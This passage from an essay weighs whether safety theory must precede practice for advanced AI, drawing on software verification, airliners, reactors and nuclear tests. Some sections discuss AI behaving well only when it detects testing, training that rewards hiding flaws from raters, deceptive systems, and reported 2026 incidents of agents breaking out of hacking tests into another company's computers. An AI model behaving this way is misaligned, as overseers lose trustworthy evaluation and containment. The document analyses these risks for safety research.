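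### When use differs from testing

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose one in a thousand of the office agent's real tasks is of a kind that the testers never tried. The tests put no limit on how often it fails at those. After a million clean trials, its overall failure rate could still be slightly over one in a thousand, which is more than 300 times the calculated bound. That would mean about 50,000 leaks a day. Another billion tests on the same kinds of task would barely lower this possible rate.

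Boilermakers could get round the problem by testing a boiler under more strain than it would meet on the river. If it held at 333 pounds per square inch, it would almost certainly hold at 110. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent test, because programs fail on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable load gets too high. They also say that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

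Testing AI systems raises additional difficulties. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. These users were looking for inputs that would make it fail, so they were not a random sample. People may also change their behaviour in response to a system. For example, drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they know the cars will give way. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. The developer's tests would then be unrepresentative of how it behaves in use, however many there were.

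So the reply is right that people can make a system work while having few grounds to trust it, but it doesn't follow that theorists can supply the missing grounds.

### seL4 and CompCert

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. One of its best-known successes is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code met the specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. It ruled out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, for every possible input, not just the tested ones.

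But the proof assumed that the compiler, some 600 lines of lower-level code and the hardware all worked correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program, so it no longer depended on the compiler. It still excluded hardware faults, and *Containment Verification* (2026) treats this kind of exclusion as a standard limitation of all formal verification. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that exploit the timing of ordinary processors to read data that should be inaccessible. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so they gave no protection against these attacks.

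A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built one called CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They generated random programs, compiled each one in several ways, and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

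They found a few bugs in CompCert too, but in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in an unverified early stage of the translation. Another arose because the mathematical description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. They found none in the verified middle section, the stage where every other compiler they tested had bugs. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a wrong translation, after about six years of computer time.

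In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they did not yet do so for any. Proofs now give that assurance for a very few problems. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product itself, and the history of both systems supports this.

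Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the same point with a spacecraft. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain flaws in the program, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing site. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20 per cent of the risk to software, which would mean that perfect software leaves about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

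### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A proof that a system will fail less than once in a billion uses does not by itself justify a belief that strong, because the proof or its assumptions may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

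A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In their example, the report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the reported one.

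As evidence of how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would deserve retraction if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. They also mention a search routine in the standard Java library that programmers used for nine years before someone found a bug in it. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a proof that this search method was correct. The proof assumed that whole numbers could be arbitrarily large, but the computer stored them with a fixed maximum, so in a very long list the sum of two positions could exceed that maximum and come out negative.

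The weakest part of a guarantee about an AI system is likely to be its description of the world. Suppose a proof puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its world model leaves out something important, in which case the chance of disaster is one in fifty. The overall risk is then one in a thousand. Improving the proof's figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to that risk, while halving the chance of such an omission would halve it.

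Inferences from tests can be flawed too, so this isn't an argument for relying on tests instead. Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, and tests and proofs tend to go wrong in different ways. For example, Yang's tests with random programs exposed a mistaken assumption in CompCert that checking the proof would not have revealed. Still, Strigini (2025) reports in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation are "so often wrong".

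### Guarantees for neural networks

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that each part of guaranteed safe AI (the world model, the specification and the verifier) is hard to build. They also allow results weaker than a proof, such as an estimated bound that improves with more computation.

Dickson thinks the world model is out of reach for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new strand of DNA is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A reader objected that supporters had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more feasible, because a program can compare a sequence with a list, but the guarantee is weaker, because the list can't include a pathogen nobody has thought of.

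The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs, makes a related complaint. He argues that a proof relative to a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world, and he would rather people spent that time studying the threats directly. He also says that even a small modern network, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for verification tools. He still favours some work on formal verification as part of a mixed portfolio.

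One way to get a strong bound is to combine weak ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs. As with N-version programming, most of the gain depends on the models failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at very low failure rates, and networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs.

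Researchers have made more progress with very small networks. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and report the largest. The networks were transformers, like those behind chatbots, but with only one layer. The researchers worked out that each network gives much more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

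They then used this explanation to shorten proofs of how often the networks are right. The explanation lets a proof treat large groups of inputs together, which avoids having to run the network on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) inputs.

| How the proof works | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Uses part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
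| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9 per cent, so the proofs that needed less computation guaranteed considerably less than the networks achieved. They fell short because an explanation never accounts for everything a network does. A proof has to assume that whatever is left unexplained does as much harm as it could, and these worst cases accumulate from one part of the network to the next. Checking every input instead is not feasible for a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different messages of 1,000 fragments.

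By June 2026, researchers were trying to replace explanations worked out by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks a network's activity into simpler features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method gave an informative bound for a single layer of a certain type, but not for the whole model, because the error terms were too large.

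*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more local approach. It certifies facts about a transformer's attention, for example that it stays on the same few items, for every input within a bounded distance of a given one. This improves on inspecting one input at a time, but a user can easily type something outside the certified region.

Much of the work on agents checks their plans and actions rather than the network. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies of this kind. Monitoring an agent while it runs was the most mature method and the only one shown to work in a commercial product, though its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. Blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agent completing its task safely. Programs that translated ordinary-language instructions into formal specifications usually produced well-formed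 results, but these often had the wrong meaning, so a verifier could correctly prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended.

Some limits on verification may be permanent. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), a preprint, claims that any sound verification system of a very general kind will be unable to certify some cases because they contain too much information, however much computing power is available. Even if this is correct, it may not matter much in practice, because a developer only needs to find one useful system that can be certified. The builders of seL4, for example, chose their design partly with the proof in mind.

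The state of the field in 2026 favours the critics on what guarantees can do now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design as a research priority but says that the necessary world models are still hard to build. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), supporters were still presenting a "vision" of world models that a system could both learn and verify. Nobody has guaranteed that a leading AI system will behave safely in open-ended use, or specified "safely" in a way that such a guarantee could use.

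### Which agendas the reply protects

The reply applies most clearly to guaranteed safe AI. Its supporters can let developers find capable systems however they like and ask only for a proof before anyone relies on them. The learning-theoretic agenda also aims at guarantees, in the form of provable bounds. The Alignment Research Center is looking for formal explanations of trained networks, which would also give grounds for confidence, though weaker ones. These programmes may fail for technical reasons, but they would still make sense even if the historians were right about how every invention came about.

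Agent foundations is a harder case, because most of it neither guarantees anything about real systems nor explains them. MIRI says so fairly plainly in an essay on its approach, where it explains that the purpose of solving a problem in principle is to find the concepts and methods a practical solution will need, and that nobody is meant to run the resulting algorithm.

The essay's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose programmers want it to make as much diamond as possible. Even with that much computing power, nobody knew how to write the program. It would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep recognising diamond if it revised that model after discovering that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The brute-force methods that MIRI discusses can predict what the program will observe,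 but they treat each hypothesis as a black box, so they provide no way to identify the diamond in it.

A proof that a system will never harm a human needs a definition of "human" that still picks out humans after the system revises its picture of the world. If agent foundations could provide that definition, it would help with the specification and the world model, where the guarantees for neural networks are weakest. The natural abstractions programme, which studies whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, would help in a similar way.

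The reply therefore protects agent foundations only if the field's concepts turn out to be necessary for a guarantee, or at least very useful, and a critic may doubt that. Life insurers set sound premiums long before Kolmogorov axiomatized probability, so people can sometimes justify their confidence with concepts that a mathematician would find unsatisfactory. The team that verified the seL4 kernel did so without a theory of agency, though a kernel doesn't revise its own model of the world.

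The reply does not defend the hope that Rice and Manheim call precise specification, at least where its advocates expect the theory to supply the design of an advanced AI system. This expectation is about where designs come from, and the order premise still counts against it to some extent.

### Whether methods of verification also come late

The critic can answer that the history of justification looks much like the history of invention, with practice coming before theory. People had been programming electronic computers for about twenty years when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare published general methods for proving programs correct in the late 1960s. They had been compiling C since the early 1970s, more than thirty years before CompCert. Gross and colleagues had to train their networks before they could work out how the networks functioned and prove anything about them. Even Dalrymple and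 colleagues support their case with an example in which the theory came late. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better steel and stricter inspection presumably deserve part of the credit, as with boilers, but engineers were building bridges before they had that understanding.

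This is a good reply to anyone who expects to finish the theory of trustworthy AI before there are AI systems to study. Verification requires a precise description of what is being verified, and people usually learn what to describe by building examples. This also suggests that theorists who study trained networks will make faster progress on guarantees than those who study idealised agents, although the slow progress of compact proofs is a reason for some doubt.

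The same history is less helpful to a critic who thinks practice alone will be enough. Klein's team learned from earlier kernels, then wrote a new one together with its proof, rather than proving an existing kernel correct. Leroy's team likewise wrote a new compiler. In both cases, people had already built systems of the same kind without proofs, but the new system had its proof before anybody had to trust it with something important. Theory-first researchers could accept the same order for AI, provided that people can survive the failures of the unverified systems they learn from.

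## Whether safety-critical technology needs theory first

MIRI's researchers doubt that people can keep surviving such failures. Soares and Fallenstein claimed in 2014 that some theoretical insights have to come first in applications where mistakes can kill people. If so, many of the examples that LeCun and his opponents cite are irrelevant, because nobody dies when a telescope gives a blurred image. But engineers have built many machines that kill people when they fail, so we can check what those engineers knew beforehand.

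In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, Soares illustrates the claim with a civilisation that has aircraft but no calculus or celestial mechanics, and wants to land people on the Moon. With enough money and failed launches, it might get a rocket into space, but it wouldn't know where to point it. Soares thinks its theorists should begin with an easier question, such as how fast and at what angle to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round, airless Earth. He argues that people who can't answer this question aren't ready to attempt the Moon, even though, as an engineer might object, nobody is going to fire a rocket from a cannon.

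He distinguishes this work from safety engineering, such as strong materials and escape systems. He considers safety engineering indispensable, but nobody can use it to work out where the rocket will go. Without calculus, the course everyone thought led to the Moon would take the crew somewhere else.

A LessWrong reader of *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* questioned its analogy between AI and the Moon landing. People have had rockets since at least the tenth century, but they couldn't reach the Moon until they had calculus and celestial mechanics. Most of the theory they needed to get there safely was needed to get there at all. If AI is similar, developers without the theory won't build very capable AI, so there is less to worry about. MIRI expects AI to be different because it thinks a system with a flawed decision theory could still be smarter than people. MIRI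 may be right, but the Moon landing isn't evidence for its view.

Theory alone was not enough to reach the Moon either. NASA had Newton's mechanics from the start, but its first six Ranger probes all failed between 1961 and 1964.

### Airliners

In 1929 there were 51 fatal accidents on commercial aeroplanes, about one for every million miles flown. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, calculates in a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The real number is a tiny fraction of that. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that people misunderstand how the industry became so safe, and that this makes them too confident about other dangerous technologies.

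American regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of a billion hours between failures, which no feasible test can demonstrate. Officially, they get round this by testing the parts and multiplying their chances of failure. If each of two engines has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million. But birds fly in flocks, so if one engine sucks in a bird, the other is more likely to do so too. Engineers test how engines cope with bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds from a cannon into a running engine, and experts still disagree about the number, type and speed of birds to use.

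In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) concludes that such calculations can't justify a figure like one in a billion. Yet the figures turn out to be about right. He cites an estimate that someone would have to take a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better than even chance of dying in a crash.

Downer's explanation is that regulators mostly rely on how earlier airliners performed. They satisfy themselves that a new airliner differs only slightly from those and infer that it will be about as safe. This works because manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost seventy years. They waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, although both save weight and therefore fuel. Downer acknowledges that other researchers found many aviation engineers who considered composites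 a radical change, so the design has been only relatively stable.

The industry made the basic design safe by investigating its failures. In the early 1950s, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised the cabin until it split near the corner of a window. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for this kind of fatigue, but had first overloaded it, which happened to strengthen the metal around the windows. Downer attributes airliners' oval windows to these accidents.

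*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls accidents like these "epistemic accidents". They happen because engineers' reasonable beliefs turn out to be false, and Downer thinks they are unavoidable and more likely in highly innovative systems. His *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains why they get harder to prevent. To build something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must foresee whatever might go wrong in 10,000 hours. For each further factor of ten, they must foresee events ten times rarer, and at some point they can learn about such events only from experience.

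A rough calculation shows how many accidents this could take. Suppose investigators learn enough from each crash to remove a fraction *f* of the remaining risk. To cut the accident rate by a factor of 1,000, they need *n* crashes, where

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1/1,000

*n* is 687 if *f* is 1 per cent and 135 if *f* is 5 per cent. Airlines also investigate near misses, which reduces the toll, but they still needed a great many crashes.

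Concorde is Downer's example of what happens when engineers give up the stable design. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing, new alloys and a nose that drooped for landing. Only 14 entered service, making about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one crashed, in July 2000. Downer says that, on this record, Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. But a single crash leaves the true rate very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in two million.

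So airliners count against MIRI's claim as Soares and Fallenstein worded it. Mistakes killed thousands of people, and the industry became extraordinarily safe largely by making and studying those mistakes. Engineers used theory, and Downer considers rigorous analysis vital, but nobody had to foresee metal fatigue at the corner of a window before carrying passengers. Whether airlines should have carried passengers before engineers understood such dangers is a separate question.

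### Nuclear reactors

Physicists did have some of the theory first here. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they already knew that a small share of the neutrons from splitting uranium, less than 1 per cent, comes out seconds late. As long as the chain reaction needs those late neutrons to keep going, its power rises slowly enough for people to control. If it can keep going without them, its power could multiply many times over in less than a second. Fermi's team were running a new kind of machine in the middle of a city, so this is a strong example of an insight that had to come first. Other physicists had discovered the late neutrons in 1939 through experiments on uranium.

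Knowing how to control a chain reaction did not make power stations reliable. Downer reports estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher rate than official assessments predicted. The world had about 400 working reactors in 2011, so one meltdown per 3,000 years of reactor operation would mean one every seven or eight years.

Regulators can't assess reactors as they assess airliners, because there are too few reactors and they differ too much. If all 400 had run without a fault for sixty years, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours, well short of a billion. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries explained that their plants had different designs. Downer points out that if one plant's accidents are poor evidence about other plants, its accident-free years are poor evidence too. Nuclear regulators therefore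 have to rely on the calculations that aviation regulators only appear to rely on. At Fukushima, those calculations included mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could all fail together.

Downer is probably too pessimistic about how much reactor operators can learn. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time. No adequate warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck in 1979 and part of the core melted. The American industry then set up an institute to share such experience, and emergency shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades. Lessons from one plant can apply to another of a different design if both use the same faulty valve. But this learning concerned fairly common faults, and it can't confirm a prediction about an accident that should almost never happen.

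Reactors therefore support part of MIRI's claim, because some understanding did come first and it mattered. But they weaken another part, because operators still suffered meltdowns that knowing the physics of chain reactions could not have prevented. Those meltdowns resulted from problems with valves and training, and from the height of waves.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion released enough heat to set off more fusion around it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere, and nobody could run a trial to find out whether it would.

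Hans Bethe soon concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion. Fusion would spread through the air only if the burning region produced energy faster than it lost it. In air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse, fast-moving electrons radiate energy away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed a rate at the high end of what seemed possible and found that the losses still exceeded the gains.

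The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is the best historical precedent for MIRI's position. Ignition would have killed everyone, so physicists looked for grounds to rule it out before the first test, and they found them in theory. But they did not have to invent that theory, because they could apply established physics of nuclei, radiation and hot gases, which others had tested in experiments for unrelated reasons. When they didn't know a quantity, they could assume a pessimistic value. A few people did the work in a short time. Agent foundations researchers have no comparable stock of tested laws about capable agents, and much of their work is a search for the right concepts to state such laws.

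The physicists weren't completely certain either. Konopinski and his colleagues recommended further work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory. By then, five nuclear explosions had not ignited the atmosphere, which was reassuring about bombs of that size but not about the much larger ones Teller wanted to build.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested one of these larger bombs, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

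The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily, and assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons inside the bomb split lithium-7 as well, producing more tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. Scientists needed no new foundations to understand this afterwards, because the physics the designers were using had already been tested and they had left out a reaction.

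Koon, another test in the same series, fell short of its predicted yield, producing 110 kilotons instead of about a megaton. So the people most qualified to do calculations like the one about the atmosphere got others badly wrong. This supports Ord and colleagues' warning that a safety argument may itself be flawed.

Unlike the physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, so omitting a reaction made their answer wrong. The physicists wanted only to know whether the worst case was safe, and their pessimistic assumptions gave them some protection against what they didn't know. If Bravo's designers had assumed that all the lithium would burn, the fleet would have waited further away.

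### When people can learn from failure

These cases differ in three respects that determine whether iterative design can make a technology reliable: whether people can survive its failures, whether they can see the failures and trace the causes, and whether later systems resemble earlier ones closely enough for the lessons to apply.

| Case | Could people survive a failure? | Could they see it and find the cause? | Did later systems resemble earlier ones? | Main grounds for trust |
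|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes | Usually | Closely | Service record |
| Reactors | Yes, at great cost | Usually, but with few cases | Loosely | Calculation |
| Castle Bravo | Yes | Yes, almost at once | Partly, with a new kind of fuel | Calculation and earlier tests |
| Atmospheric ignition | No | Nobody would be left to look | There was nothing earlier | Worst-case calculation |

Steamboat boilers met all three conditions, though their failures killed thousands of people. MIRI's claim is more plausible if it applies only to technologies that fall far short of at least one condition. Whether society can bear the number of failures that learning would take matters more than whether a machine can kill people.

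Even then, people need some good reason beforehand to expect success, and theory is only one source of it. Others include smaller-scale trials, large safety margins and a design that limits the damage. The likeness premise is that advanced AI resembles the technologies in which practice could come before theory, so its truth depends on how far AI meets the three conditions.

### Whether people could survive AI failures

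Humanity has survived every AI failure so far, but Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that this will stop being true. He thinks that at some level of capability, a system that doesn't share our goals could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but he argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He says that with unlimited retries people would probably work out how to do it within a hundred years. He would accept a system without a proof of its safety if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people and could prevent others from building a dangerous one.

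To illustrate what is missing, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a century in the future, full of simple methods that work reliably. He compares them to a change that made neural networks much easier to train. Researchers had passed signals through a complicated S-shaped function for decades before they got better results from max(*x*, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers could find a trick like that by experiment and explain it afterwards. So even if Yudkowsky is right that developers need methods that will work on the first critical try, it doesn't follow that they need a theory to find such methods or to know that they have found them.

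Critics can deny that a single failure would be final. Perhaps no system will become powerful enough to defeat everyone else, or other AI systems will help to contain one that goes wrong. These are predictions about the future balance of power, and aviation offers little evidence about them because an airliner that fails can't stop investigators.

MIRI chose its research problems partly by asking which ones people had to solve before they could safely hand them over to a machine. A commenter on a MIRI essay asked why researchers couldn't test safety long before superintelligence. The commenter suggested, for example, starting with a hundred childlike AI systems and keeping the safest designs as the population grew more capable. Failures in these tests would be survivable, but the tests would help only if a design that is safe in a childlike system stays safe in a much more capable one.

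### Whether developers would see the failures

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* focuses on failures that nobody notices. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the program from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings works the same way, because it rewards a network for hiding problems that raters notice as well as for removing them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training will favour any kind of mistake that raters regularly overlook.

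His other examples involve people who don't know what to look for. In one, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works, but never asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. A real case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's brains. The damage took decades of use on a huge scale to become clear, and no short laboratory test of an engine would have revealed it.

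Wentworth also argues that people should work mainly on the cases where iterative design fails, because we probably survive the others anyway. This is advice about where extra effort is most useful, and it doesn't show that those cases are likely. It also depends on developers iterating competently where iteration works, and the steamboat owners didn't. A reader of the post added that iterative design rarely works completely or fails completely. Researchers can often restate a difficult problem to get quicker feedback on it, for instance by setting up a small experiment in which a network conceals something and trying to detect the concealment.

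Unlike investigators of an airliner crash, AI developers can keep a complete record of what a system read and wrote, then rerun the system from just before the failure, changing one thing at a time. However, a record of what a network did does not by itself explain why it did it, and developers will replay a failure only after they notice it.

### Whether later systems resemble earlier ones

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the most direct case that future AI systems will resemble current ones. If future systems are to some extent scaled-up versions of today's, developers can test safety techniques on the models they have and expect the lessons to carry over. The essay also gives this as a reason to doubt that a theory-first approach will work on later models if it shows no sign of working on current ones.

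AI developers have kept to one basic design for some time. Most leading language models descend from the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. But unlike Boeing, AI developers replace their best models within months, because the new model can do things the old one couldn't. A new airliner does roughly the same job as the last one. Downer's inference from past airliners to new ones depends on both the design and the job staying the same, and in AI only the design has been fairly stable.

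Yudkowsky thinks that greater capability will bring new problems. Developers can't learn how a deceptive system behaves from one that can't deceive them. He suggests that if deception appears about midway among the problems of superintelligence, around half of them will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. He makes it fairly clear that the half is a guess. Developers can try to provoke some of the later problems early, in weaker systems, but he doubts that they would think of all the dangerous ones.

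A critic of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares prefers to compare alignment to raising an army that will not stage a coup. Governments have no theory of loyalty, so they rely on training, institutions and tests that give moderately encouraging evidence. The hard part is knowing whether soldiers who obey in peacetime will obey in a crisis. The comparison seems fair. It isn't very comforting, since many armies have staged coups, but it shows that people sometimes make capable agents tolerably reliable without a theory of them.

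### Olah's scale and the steam engine

Chris Olah drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics, to impossible. He meant it to show that people should divide their efforts among different approaches, because nobody knows where on the scale the problem lies. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in 2025 to argue that if developers only need to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine and they can manage it. He thought that harder problems probably lay ahead.

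Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that developers could easily fail even at the steam-engine level. His example was Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 and, according to legend, drove it into a wall because he hadn't given it adequate brakes. Steam pumps had been working for decades by then, but they didn't need brakes. Dickens asked readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that they would die if they got it wrong.

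Readers objected that "steam-engine world" presumably means a world in which developers don't have to succeed on the first try, so Dickens had changed the meaning of the term. They also argued that progress in AI is continuous, so before developers train a superintelligence, they will train many slightly weaker systems with much the same design. New problems could appear at any step, but that doesn't make them likely, especially if the last few steps brought none. Dickens accepted that if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, people will probably be all right, though he still put the chance of extinction in that case at about 10 per cent.

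The first objection is correct about Olah's term, but it also exposes a weakness in the scale, which combines how much there is to learn with how many failures people can tolerate while learning it. Dickens and his critics disagree mainly about how many failures are tolerable. The steam engine was fairly easy to develop partly because engineers could keep building bad ones. Apollo's engineers could also try again after a failure. When three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft before sending anyone to the Moon.

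The reply about continuity is partly right, because small steps make it more likely that lessons carry over, but they don't guarantee it. Pressure in steam boilers could rise by small amounts, yet high-pressure boilers killed far more people than Watt's engines had. The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified version of an airliner that had flown since the 1960s. Boeing added software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators had treated the change as minor, and Downer notes that nobody can define exactly what counts as a light modification.

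After those crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed the software. Continuity helps most when a new problem first appears in a mild form or in a system that people can still switch off. Developers have begun to get some evidence about how often AI problems will appear this way.

### The incidents of 2026

In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that OpenAI had been testing on hacking tasks. The agents had gone outside the test and broken into another company's computers. In other incidents that year, AI agents also acted outside the limits of their tests.

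Supporters of iterative design can treat these incidents like the near misses whose investigation made flying safer. People survived them, noticed them, investigated them and published their findings. The agents were also far less capable than the systems that worry Yudkowsky, so developers got an early warning with tolerable harm.

Theory-first researchers can point out that the failures happened during tests. A test site has to contain whatever goes wrong, as Bache's quarry did, but here the site did not. A more capable system might do much more damage before anyone switched it off.

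Both readings are reasonable, and the incidents don't settle which is better. They are good evidence that people can survive failures of current systems, which few people doubted, but weaker evidence that failures will be visible. A break-in leaves traces and a victim likely to complain, whereas a system that quietly gave biased advice would leave neither, and nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed. The incidents also weaken one argument for relying on practice, that developers can safely observe bad behaviour in testing before it matters. They most directly suggest a need for better containment, which is mostly ordinary computer security and requires no theory of agency.

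### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training of the most capable models continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The developer has to make the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer can reject it. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

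The proposal supports an important part of MIRI's position, because developers who must justify training a system before they train it can't rely only on building it and seeing what happens. The requirement also applies earlier than in aviation, where a manufacturer may build and fly a prototype before it has permission to carry passengers. Requiring justification that early makes sense if a system can do harm during training or testing.

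But a safety case needn't contain new theory. A developer might argue that the next model will be too weak to do serious damage, that its computers are well isolated, or that monitors would catch it in time, and support these claims with experiments on earlier models. Such arguments depend heavily on the new model resembling the old ones, so they should be fairly convincing for a small step in capability and much less so for a large one. A theory of which properties survive an increase in capability would be very useful, though nobody has one yet.

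Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case, finished about a year earlier, was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for over thirty years.

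## Whether theory can be right about a technology not yet built

Suppose people need a theory before they can trust very capable AI, because testing can't establish enough and nobody would survive the worst failures. A critic can accept this and still doubt agent foundations. Theorists who write about a machine before anyone has built it must guess what it will be like, and if they guess wrong, their theorems won't apply to it, even if the proofs are correct.

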